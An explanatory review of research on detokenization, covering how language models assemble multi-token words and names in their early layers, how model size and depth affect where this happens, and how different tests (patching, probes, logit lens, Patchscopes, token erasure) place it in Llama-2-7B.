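# Model size and the layer at which language models assemble words and names from several tokens

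## Tokens, layers and the question about model size

Before a language model receives text, a tokenizer cuts it into units from a fixed list, called tokens, and many words and names are split into several tokens. The model's early layers then combine these tokens into one internal representation of the whole word or name, a process called detokenization. Researchers have observed this in models of many sizes. It is harder to say whether larger models finish detokenization in earlier layers than smaller ones, partly because "earlier" and "larger" each have more than one meaning.

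Language models process text in units called tokens, and the list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Developers usually create this list before training with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) explains that the procedure leaves frequent words whole and splits rare ones. The splits depend on the statistics of a body of text, not on meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, splits into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore stands for the space before the word. None of the four tokens means north or east. Capitalization can also change the split, so "Hawaii" becomes two tokens but "hawaii" becomes four.

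Names and fixed phrases pose the same problem at the level of whole words. The meanings of "break" and "leg" don't predict the meaning of "break a leg", and the "Young" in "Neil Young" doesn't describe his age. A multi-token concept is a word, name or phrase that has one meaning as a whole but reaches the model as two or more tokens.

### What happens in a layer

Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model takes from a table with one entry per vocabulary item. At this stage the token `he` has the same vector in every word that contains it. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, a layer has two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read from the residual stream, the running vector at each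 token position, and both add their output to it. If x stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. The vector at any depth is therefore the original table entry plus everything that the layers so far have added.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds the weighted sum of their contents. The MLP applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. So the vector at `astern` contains no information from `_n`, `ort` or `he` until attention brings some there, and only then can an MLP process the combination.

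Attention in these models also passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The position of `_n` therefore never receives anything about `ort`, and all four pieces are first available at `astern`. This is why nearly all research on the subject reads the vector at the last-token position. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle. At "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so a model can add facts about Seattle only once it reaches "Needle". They allow for exceptions such as `The`, `E` and `iff`, after which there is little doubt about which tower is coming.

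An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues supports the choice of position. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors, to distinguish real split words from nonsense made by shuffling the tokens. The probe was right up to 89% of the time at the last token. At the token before that, in words of three or more tokens, it was right only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy evidently depended on the word being complete, not just on a familiar run of fragments.

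### Where the idea came from

The term dates from *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained models with a modified MLP, hoping to make single neurons easier to interpret. A neuron is one unit of the MLP, and it fires more or less strongly on each token. They looked through the passages on which a given neuron fired most strongly. In models of 16 to 64 layers, many early neurons responded to the end of a split word. One fired on the `ing` of "Trending", which was split into `Trend` and `ing`. Others, as Feucht and colleagues recall, fired on the last token of famous people's names. Elhage and colleagues said these layers "de-tokenize". Near the output they found roughly the reverse. A neuron in the last layer fired on `st` and raised the probability of `rag`, as part of writing "stragglers". They called this picture very preliminary, and later added a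 warning that the strongest activations show only what a neuron does when it fires strongly.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found support for this warning in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They searched for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either of its words in other contexts. They tried 21 compounds and found many neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons did identify "social security" with almost no errors. A whole word thus seems to correspond to a pattern across several neurons, and there is probably no single neuron for "northeastern".

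Gurnee and colleagues also compared models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were surprised by how little the results for compound words changed with size. Because they used the best layer of each model, the comparison shows how many neurons a compound needs but not at which layer the model combines its words.

Later researchers generalized the observation into a "detokenization hypothesis". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes it as the idea that a language model first turns raw tokens into coherent entities, using their immediate context. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, use "detokenization" to mean combining word fragments into word-level representations, and they place this process in roughly the first third of the network.

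### Layer number and relative depth

When a concept spans several tokens, the vector at the last token's position comes to represent the whole concept after some layer. The question is whether the first such layer comes earlier in a larger model.

The point at which a model has put a word together can be given as a layer number, counted from the input, or as a relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. The two measures can rank models differently. For example, if a small 12-layer model has a word together after layer 3 and a large 48-layer model has it together after layer 6, the large model finishes later by layer number but earlier by relative depth, at 12.5% of its layers against 25%.

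Neither layer number nor relative depth is the right measure in general. Layer number counts how many successive steps of computation the job takes. Relative depth is the share of the network's layers completed by that point, which makes models with different layer counts comparable. There is some evidence that this comparison is meaningful. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fits a linear map between two models of different depth and reports that layers at the same relative position match best, as if the deeper model spread the same kind of computation over more layers. But *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, cautions that two layers at equal relative depth need not perform identical computations. Also, a job that takes three layers in every model will take up a smaller share of the network as models get deeper, even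 though the job is the same.

Researchers number layers differently. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, counts from one and divides by the total number of layers. Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so their Layer 2 is the third layer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* also counts from zero but divides by the total minus one. In a 16-layer model, the third layer is at 19% depth by Manek's formula and 13% by the formula in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*. This difference hardly matters for something that happens halfway through the network, but detokenization happens within the first few layers, where the difference can be as large as the effect under study.

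The answer matters to anyone looking for a concept inside a model, because they need to know which layer to read. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the best layer for reading off answers lay at 56–70% of depth in all five models. But Manek found that the layer at which a probe best detects whether a model is being tested moved from 96% of depth in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 2% in the 14-billion-parameter version. The answer also matters for judging whether findings on small models, which are far easier to take apart, carry over to large ones.

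### What "larger" can mean

People usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Extra parameters can go into more layers, into greater width, which is the length of the vector at each position, or into both. Greater width lets a model do more within each layer. Developers divide parameters between width and layers very differently, so a larger model can have fewer layers. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, while OPT-6.7B, more than four times as large, has 32 layers.

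Models of different sizes often also differ in training data and vocabulary. Developers tend to train bigger models on more text, and the difference in vocabulary is easier to overlook. Llama-3-8b is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7b, but its vocabulary has 128,000 entries against 32,000, so the older model splits some words that are single tokens in the newer one. Busigin and Pinter found that, of 338,850 candidate words, the GPT-2 tokenizer keeps 7,521 whole and the Gemma-2-2B tokenizer keeps 28,006. A comparison of two such models therefore also involves different sets of split words.

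The remedy is a size series, a set of models from one family that share a tokenizer, design and training data and differ mainly in size. The cleanest public example is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for such comparisons. All its models use the same tokenizer and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same data in the same order. The last column of the table below shows how the relative depth of the fourth layer, counting from one, changes across the series.

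| Pythia model | Parameters without token tables | Layers | Width | Relative depth of the fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 67% |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 33% |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 17% |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 25% |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 17% |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 13% |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 13% |
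| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 11% |

Layer count does not rise steadily with size. The 410M model has 24 layers, the 1B model has 16, and the 6.9B model has 32. If all three assembled a word in their fourth layer, the relative depth of that layer would rise from the 410M model to the 1B model and then fall in the 6.9B model, although the number of steps would be the same. The names of the smallest models are also slightly misleading. Nearly three quarters of the parameters in the 70M model are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which is why Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these out when measuring size.

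This unevenness makes it possible to vary width and depth almost separately. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention component), but the second is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also share their layer and head counts but differ in width. From 1B to 1.4B, the width stays the same and the number of layers rises from 16 to 24, though the number of heads also doubles. Learning rates differ slightly across the models, so none of these comparisons completely isolates width or depth.

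The design of Pythia's layers also affects the count. Attention and the MLP run in parallel, so that x″ = x + attention(x) + MLP(x), and the MLP cannot use the same layer's attention output. The first layer's MLP therefore receives information from only one token, as Gurnee and colleagues note, and the second layer's MLP is the earliest that can respond to a pair. In the standard design, the first layer's MLP can already do this. This difference in design alone may explain a one-layer difference between a Pythia model and a Llama model.

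The layer at which a function appears can also vary by chance. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs with different random starts for each. He looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which is the first half of the word when the model processes the second token of a two-token word. These heads emerged at about the same point of training in every run, somewhat sooner in the larger models, but their position in the network was less consistent between runs and varied still more between sizes. With only one trained model per size, a one-layer difference caused by size is hard to distinguish from random variation between runs.

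## How a model assembles a word from its pieces

Researchers have studied detokenization most closely in Llama-2-7B. Two groups, using different methods, describe the same two steps in this model. Attention copies information from a word's earlier tokens to the position of its last token, and the MLPs at that position then turn the combined information into a vector for the whole word. Both groups count layers from zero.

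### Attention, then the MLPs

Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and measured how strongly the second token attended to the first in each layer. For comparison, they measured how strongly single-token words attended to the preceding token. In both cases attention was high in the first two or three layers and then fell, by up to 90% for the two-token words. The two-token words attended more to the preceding token than the single-token words did in Layers 1 and 2, and less from Layer 3 to Layer 17. The last token of a word thus attends strongly to the rest of the word for about two layers and only weakly after that.

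To see what the MLPs add, they used the logit lens, a method that finds the vocabulary item whose vector best matches an internal vector. They put typos into single-token words, which split the words into several tokens ("develoment" becomes `de`, `vel` and `oment`). They then looked for the correctly spelled word in each MLP's output and in the residual stream, to which the MLP adds its output. The word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. The MLP outputs matched the right word at some layer in 70% of cases.

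Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model needs these MLP outputs. They took single-token words that end in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the ending, so that "eating" reached the model as `eat` and `ing`. Wherever the logit lens decoded an MLP output at the last token as the whole word, they set that output to zero. This affected about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32. The share of words that the logit lens could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

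That drop is less informative than it looks, because the logit lens was used both to choose which outputs to remove and to score the result. The residual stream is a sum, so removing the terms that point towards a word's vocabulary vector will make the sum point there less, whether or not the model uses those terms.

A second test avoids this problem by scoring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token country names in two and asked the model for the capital. It was right 95% of the time with the names intact and 88% with them split. Removing random MLP outputs reduced the 88% to 74%, and removing the ones that carried the country's name reduced it to 41%, so about 33 points of the loss are specific to those outputs. This effect is smaller than the fall from 85% to 18%, but independent evidence is a better guide to what the model uses.

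### Comparing a split word with the whole word

To find which components assemble a word from its tokens, Busigin and Pinter needed a way to measure how well the assembly succeeded. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and gave the model each word twice, once as a single token and once artificially split. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors at the last token in Layer 30, the second-to-last layer. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Busigin and Pinter avoided the final layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

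Canonicity varies a lot between splits of the same word. After `ad` and `vanced`, the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the whole word "advanced", such as "technology". After `advance` and `d`, it predicts `raft` and `iet`, as if the `d` were the start of "draft" or "diet". Across all the words, the model's top prediction matched the one it made after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the fifth with the lowest.

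Canonicity needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it cannot cover the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits. A model might also represent a word adequately with a vector unlike the usual one, which canonicity would count as a failure. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models recognize the meaning of artificial splits they never saw in training, although only instruction-tuned models continue such text fluently. But how well models handle unusual splits varies substantially between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), and Busigin and Pinter tested only English.

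### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter's main idea was to pair a successful split with a failed one that shares one of its two tokens. Some pairs share the last token. For example, `po` + `or` gives a good representation of "poor" (canonicity 0.91), while `err` + `or` gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). Both have `or` at the last position, so any difference between the vectors there must have come from the first token, through attention. Other pairs share the first token, such as `fo` + `lder` (0.94) and `fo` + `od` (0.51). Attention reads from the same first token in both words, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last token. Busigin and Pinter built over 6,000 pairs of each type.

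They compared the members of each pair by activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They copied one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed run, let the failed run finish, and checked whether its Layer 30 vector now resembled the successful run's word. For `err` + `or`, they checked whether the model ended up with a vector for "poor".

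In the pairs with a shared ending, copying the Layer 1 attention output had the largest effect of any single component. Similarity to the successful run's word averaged 0.44 before the patch and 0.69 after it, while the successful run itself reached 0.91. The patch therefore closed

(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

of the gap. Patches before Layer 1 had no effect, since nothing from the first token had yet arrived. The best MLP patch, in Layer 2, closed 28%.

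The pattern reversed in pairs with a shared beginning, where the Layer 1 attention patch closed only 1% of the gap and the MLP patch closed 53%. The design did not guarantee the attention result, because the last token influences how much a head attends to the first. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared the attention outputs directly and found them nearly identical within pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens.

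These patches also changed what the model predicted. In the pairs with a shared ending, the model's top prediction for a failed split matched its top prediction for the relevant whole word 3.5% of the time. The attention patch raised this to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. The rate for successful splits was 60.4%, so patching one component does not fully restore either the representation or the behaviour. Most of the assembly starts in layer 1, but later layers add to it.

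Busigin and Pinter tested whether Layer 1 attention does this for any two neighbouring words by repeating the attention patch on ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token version, so the researchers scored both the word pairs and the split words by similarity to the Layer 30 vector of the successful or source run. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words. Selection may explain part of this eightfold difference, because they had chosen the split words for a large gap in canonicity and could not do the same for ordinary words. But selection alone seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

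### What attention passes on

Three attention heads carry most of the signal in Layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the two separate effects, so the heads evidently reinforce one another.

An attention head computes a "value" vector for each position, which is the content it passes on, as well as its attention weights. Busigin and Pinter found that almost the whole effect came from the first token's value vectors and that patching the weights did almost nothing. This limits what can be concluded from Kaplan and colleagues' attention curves, which show when the last token draws on earlier ones but not what content it receives.

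The output of the three heads points only very slightly towards the vocabulary vector of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe this output as a nudge, which the MLP then combines with the last token's own vector.

Another question is how attention finds the right tokens to begin with. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* answers part of it for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers, by examining the weights of the first layer without running the model on any text. In GPT-2 the vector that enters this layer is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. Before normalization into weights, the attention score between a current position i and an earlier position j is, leaving out some scaling,

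(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

where W and b are fixed weights of the attention head. Multiplying this out gives six terms, and each can be studied separately.

The term eᵢ W eⱼᵀ depends only on which two tokens are involved, so it measures their affinity. With `iens` as the current token, head 7 gives its highest affinity, out of 50,257 possible tokens, to `_sap`, which makes "sapiens". Second comes `Al`, which makes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top entries include Michael, Peter and Jesse. The affinities in head 7 also match how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text, with an average AUROC of 0.88. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

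Two of the other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. GPT-2's first layer therefore tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. The analysis covers only attention in that layer, so it does not show what the MLP does with the result. It also does not explain how the model avoids combining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

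### Does the MLP look the word up?

The two groups disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval, in which the model fetches the word's vector from an inner lexicon in the MLP weights. Busigin and Pinter think the MLP transforms its input continuously, and argue that their results rule out discrete retrieval.

The idea of retrieval goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the output of an MLP as

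y = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, f is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and the "keys" kᵢ and "values" vᵢ are rows of the two weight matrices. A key that matches x well gives its value a large weight in the sum. In a 16-layer model they found, for instance, a first-layer key that responded to text ending in "substitutes".

Busigin and Pinter found evidence against retrieval when they multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last token by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal setting, and then declined. They reasoned that retrieval would have produced a threshold or a step.

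It is doubtful that it would. The factor α is applied after the MLP has computed its output, however it did so. Suppose the MLP were a strict dictionary that returned one stored vector v for "poor" and nothing for an unknown combination. The residual stream after the MLP would then be r + αv, where r is the vector before it. If r and v are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between r + αv and the normal result r + v is

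(1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²))

which is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 2 and 0.86 at α = 4. So a strict dictionary also produces a smooth rise to α = 1 followed by a decline. The real measurement comes 29 layers later, and those layers could have turned a smooth change into a step. That they did not is informative about them, but not about how the Layer 1 MLP arrived at its output.

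Finding a threshold in the MLP would require varying its input. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did something similar for whole models. They gradually blended the vectors of two prompts that differed in the last word, after the first layer, and measured the change in the final output. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When they were similar, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly even rate. Blending the inputs to the Layer 1 MLP for two split words would test retrieval more directly. The results would need to be examined one word at a time, since averaging over jumps at different points can produce a smooth curve.

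Google DeepMind's interpretability team varied the input to MLPs in a study of how a model recalls an athlete's sport from a two-token name. If an MLP processed first names and surnames separately and added the results, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs they examined were 60–70% of the way from this additive pattern to one in which the average for the swapped names is no closer to the average for the real names than an average for arbitrary unknown names would be. The figure was 20–40% when the weights were randomly shuffled. Trained MLPs therefore respond to the particular combination of names, as a lookup requires, but a continuous nonlinear transformation can also do this.

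The team also tested two strict versions of lookup, and both failed. In the first, individual neurons detect a full name in a single step and retrieve every stored fact about the person. The same neurons would then be important for every fact about Michael Jordan, but they were not. In the second, early MLPs scramble each combination of tokens into a distinctive code, whether or not the name is real, and later MLPs look up the code. But the early MLPs produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, and the athlete's sport became gradually easier to read from layer to layer.

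All this is compatible with a looser version of lookup, which is the version its proponents hold. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10–50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. Kaplan and colleagues likewise call their lexicon "soft" and say that it combines several vectors to form a word. MLPs can also store facts even though they are continuous functions. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) gives a method for constructing MLPs that provably store a given set of facts. The scaling experiment therefore does little to settle the disagreement, part of which may be about terminology.

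The two studies differ more concretely on which MLPs matter. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, MLP outputs begin to carry the whole word around Layers 3 and 4. Busigin and Pinter found that zeroing the MLP in Layer 0 or Layer 1 reduced canonicity from 0.95 to about 0.78, while zeroing any single MLP after Layer 3 left it above 0.93. The results may differ because the logit lens detects an MLP output only once it resembles the word's vocabulary vector, and so could miss essential work that earlier MLPs do in another form.

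### Why longer words take more layers

The experiments so far mostly concern words of two tokens. Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six tokens, using pairs that differ only in the first, such as `ant` + `ic` + `ipa` + `tion` and `part` + `ic` + `ipa` + `tion`. These pairs are the hardest case because the information that distinguishes the two words has to move the furthest, from the first token to the last.

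In this experiment, they patched the entire residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. The 80% depth is the first layer at which this patch closes at least 80% of the canonicity gap. By that layer, the vector at the last token contains most of what the model needs to represent the word. The 80% depth is Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words, and Layer 6 for six-token words, so the third token adds about three layers and the next three together add only about one.

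The depth depends on a token's distance from the end of the word as well as on the word's length. In three-token words that differ only in the middle token, the 80% depth is Layer 3 instead of Layer 5. The middle token is right next to the last one, while information from the first token has to move past the middle token.

Some of that information travels through the middle tokens. Busigin and Pinter showed this by copying vectors in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, at the middle positions only. Both runs have the same tokens there, so the vectors can differ only in what they have picked up from the first token. Canonicity at the last token fell, so the last token had been getting information about the first token from the middle ones. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word.

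Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These drops are larger than they seem, because even failed splits usually keep about half the canonicity of successful ones. In five-token words, the combined drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing one position at a time. The relays can evidently compensate for one another to some extent, and longer words have more of them, which is probably why additional tokens after the third make so little difference.

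The step from two tokens to three matters most when comparing models. If one model's tokenizer splits a name into two tokens and another's splits it into three, the second model may finish assembling the name about three layers later for that reason alone, whatever its size.

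## What counts as assembled, and where each test finds it

Researchers have applied at least five tests of detokenization to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and the results range from Layer 2 to Layer 15. If a small model and a large model were given different tests, the difference in their results would therefore mostly reflect the tests. Layer numbers in this section count from zero.

Using patching, Busigin and Pinter found the earliest result, an 80% depth of Layer 2 for two-token words. The other four tests define success differently.

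### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish words from nonwords and measured its accuracy at every layer. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens from a collection of books. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position, so `ing` still came last. The probe labelled each new vector according to the four closest vectors in its training set.

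Accuracy at telling words from nonwords was close to chance in the first layers. It rose over Layers 2 to 6 and stayed high until about Layer 20, with a peak of 89% at Layer 13. The layer of assembly could therefore be Layer 2, where the rise starts, Layer 6, where it ends, or Layer 13, where accuracy is highest. A comparison between models has to use the same point on the curve as well as the same test.

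A nearest-neighbour probe also detects a property only once that property strongly influences the overall distance between vectors. Busigin and Pinter instead trained a probe that measures how far a vector points in a single direction. At Layer 2, it distinguished the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity from the fifth with the lowest, with an AUROC of 0.94. This task is easier because it leaves out the middle 60% of splits, and it compares good and bad splits of real words rather than words and nonwords. Still, the probe worked well at a layer where Kaplan and colleagues' probe had barely started to improve.

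The word probe's errors suggest that it measures familiarity. It classified "Unitarianism" as gibberish and "nonwith" as a word. The probe could also be right when the vector doesn't identify a particular word, because it only has to detect that the tokens form some word.

### Matching the vector to the vocabulary

The logit lens tests for a particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia text, split them at random into two to five tokens and gave each one to the model after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the article. They counted a success when the vector at the last token matched the whole word's entry in the model's input table better than any other entry. The success rate was high from Layer 8, exceeded 80% at Layer 15 and then fell, possibly because the vector had begun to represent the next token. The match succeeded in at least one layer for 93.2%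 of the words. When a typo caused the split, the success rate peaked at about 40%, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer.

This test itself causes part of the delay. If the model receives "cats" as `ca` and `ts`, the vector at the last position starts as the table entry for `ts`, so it perfectly matches the wrong item. Each layer adds to this vector without deleting what was there. "Cats" becomes the closest match only when the additions outweigh the starting point, which may be long after the model has assembled the word.

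The exact layers are also uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues' text puts the peak at Layer 15, but the caption of the corresponding figure puts it at Layers 16–17, with the curve rising from Layer 4. Their other curves have similar discrepancies of one to three layers. A difference of that size between two published models would be weak evidence that the models really differ.

### Having the model repeat the word

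Words that the tokenizer always splits have no table entry to match. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into another prompt and has the model express its meaning in words. They told the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced that word with the original word's last-token vector from an earlier run. They counted a success when the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word.

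The model could do this for 64% of words using vectors from Layers 5 to 7. The rate began to rise around Layer 3 or 4 and fell after Layer 7. No layer's vectors worked for 22.6% of words.

This test succeeds at a much earlier layer than the logit lens, even though it requires the model to spell out the word. This is probably because the inserted vector enters the new prompt at the input and passes through all 32 layers again. If the vector contains enough information to identify the word, the second run can finish assembling it, so success with a vector from Layer 5 doesn't show that the word was complete at that layer.

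Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may represent a name well without storing its spelling. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this with names from news text in Pythia and Phi models. They inserted a name's last-token vector into the model, followed by a second vector trained to make the model write out the name. The models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When the original sentence was also available, Phi-2 reproduced 93%. It could then copy the spelling from the sentence, but it still had to find where the name began and ended. The vector evidently identified many names that the model could not spell from the vector alone.

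Morand and colleagues also checked whether the vectors simply store the last few tokens, whatever they are. For random three-token sequences that ended at the end of a word, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% without the sentence and 19% with it, so the model does handle names differently from arbitrary sequences. Many of its failures on names were close in meaning to the right name, and the scoring counted "New York City" as wrong if the text had "NYC". Some of the 22.6% of words that Kaplan and colleagues never recovered may likewise have been assembled by the model, which then could not spell them from one vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest instead that these words are missing from the model's inner lexicon, but their experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

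### Losing track of the pieces

Feucht and colleagues tested what the last-token vector loses by training linear probes to identify, from a vector, the token at its own position and the tokens nearby. In the first layers, the vector at `Wars` in "Star Wars" keeps a record of `Star`. In later layers, on 5,063 prompts about subjects that Llama-2-7B knew, the probes became much worse at recovering both the last token of a name and the tokens before it. Feucht and colleagues call this loss token erasure and place it at around Layer 10. The loss also occurred at the last tokens of split words, but it was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, and tokens outside names did not show the same sharp drop.

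They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here t ranges from p to q, and i is −2 or −1. The term δ(t, i) is the drop from Layer 1 to Layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sign s is +1 if that token is in the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. The score is therefore high when the probes get worse at recovering tokens inside the sequence but not those before it.

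The score for "Star Wars" is the sum of five terms, divided by five. At `Wars`, it adds the losses of `Wars` and `Star` and subtracts the loss of the token before the name. At `Star`, it subtracts the losses of the two tokens before the name.

A sequence of any length has three subtracted terms, so longer sequences can score higher. If everything inside is lost and nothing changes outside, the score is

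(2n − 2) / (2n + 1)

or 0.4 for two tokens and 0.67 for four. Actual scores can be higher still. "Dramatic", split into `dram` and `atic`, scored 0.58 in one article, which requires the tokens before the word to have become easier to read between Layers 1 and 9. The score thus partly reflects how much the model learns about the surrounding text.

The erasure is spread over the early layers, so Layer 9 is not the layer where this method finds assembly. Feucht and colleagues chose to end their comparison there after looking at the probe curves. They also tried ending it at Layers 5, 13, 17 and 21, which was less useful because it reduced the share of words found from 1.6% to 0.2–0.3% and left the precision for words almost unchanged, at 31–33%.

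Erasure means that a linear probe can no longer read off the separate tokens, not that the model has lost the word. Morand and colleagues' models reproduced names best from vectors in the middle layers, so the spelling of many names remains recoverable there by other means. Feucht and colleagues call erasure a footprint of assembly, and it may well appear some layers after assembly takes place.

### The results side by side

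| Test | Words or names tested | What counts as success | Result in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching (Busigin and Pinter) | Single-token words, artificially split in two | The copied vector closes 80% of the canonicity gap | Layer 2 |
| Word probe (Kaplan and colleagues) | Naturally split words and shuffled nonwords | The nearest vectors have the right label | Rises over Layers 2–6, peaks at 89% at Layer 13 |
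| Patchscopes (Kaplan and colleagues) | Naturally split words | The model repeats the word exactly | 64% at Layers 5–7 |
| Token erasure (Feucht and colleagues) | Names and naturally split words | Probes can no longer read the separate tokens | Early layers, up to about Layer 10 |
| Logit lens (Kaplan and colleagues) | Single-token words, artificially split into two to five | The whole word is the best match in the vocabulary | High from Layer 8, above 80% at Layer 15 |

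Some of this spread comes from word length, since the patching result is for two-token words and the logit lens result averages over words of up to five tokens. But Busigin and Pinter's 80% depth was only Layer 6 even for six-token words, so length cannot account for the gap to Layer 15, most of which must come from how the tests define success.

### Three meanings of "assembled"

A word could count as assembled when enough information about it has reached the last token's position, when the vector there resembles the vector of the whole word, or when later layers can use the vector as the word. The tests above mix these meanings.

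Patching measures when information arrives. A vector copied from `po` + `or` after Layer 2 must already contain the necessary information from `po`, but it doesn't have to resemble "poor" yet, because the model has 28 more layers to process it before the measurement at Layer 30. The logit lens measures that resemblance. Patchscopes comes closest to measuring whether the model can use the vector as the word, although it also depends on spelling.

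*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) observed arrival and resemblance separately in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. It compared idioms such as "That was a piece of cake" with a paraphrase, "That was easy", and with near copies that lack the figurative meaning, such as "That was a slice of cake". By Layer 4, the idiom's last-token vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the paraphrase, while the near copies stayed below 0.45. Gomes then replaced individual connections between attention heads with those from the near copies to find which ones the similarity depended on. Nearly all the important exchange between tokens happened in Layers 0 to 2, whereas the figurative meaning emerged in Layers 3 to 5. The information from "piece" was apparently in the vector at "cake" for a layer or more before the model used it.

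These numbers come from eight idioms, and Gomes chose by hand how large an effect had to be to count. The method also measured similarity at Layer 4 or 5, so it could not detect any exchange in later layers. The order of the two steps is better supported than the exact layers.

A model can also fail to assemble a word after attention has delivered the information it needs. In Busigin and Pinter's examples, attention delivers the first token about as well for `fo` + `od`, which fails, as for `fo` + `lder`, which succeeds. The failure comes later, when the model combines the first token with the last.

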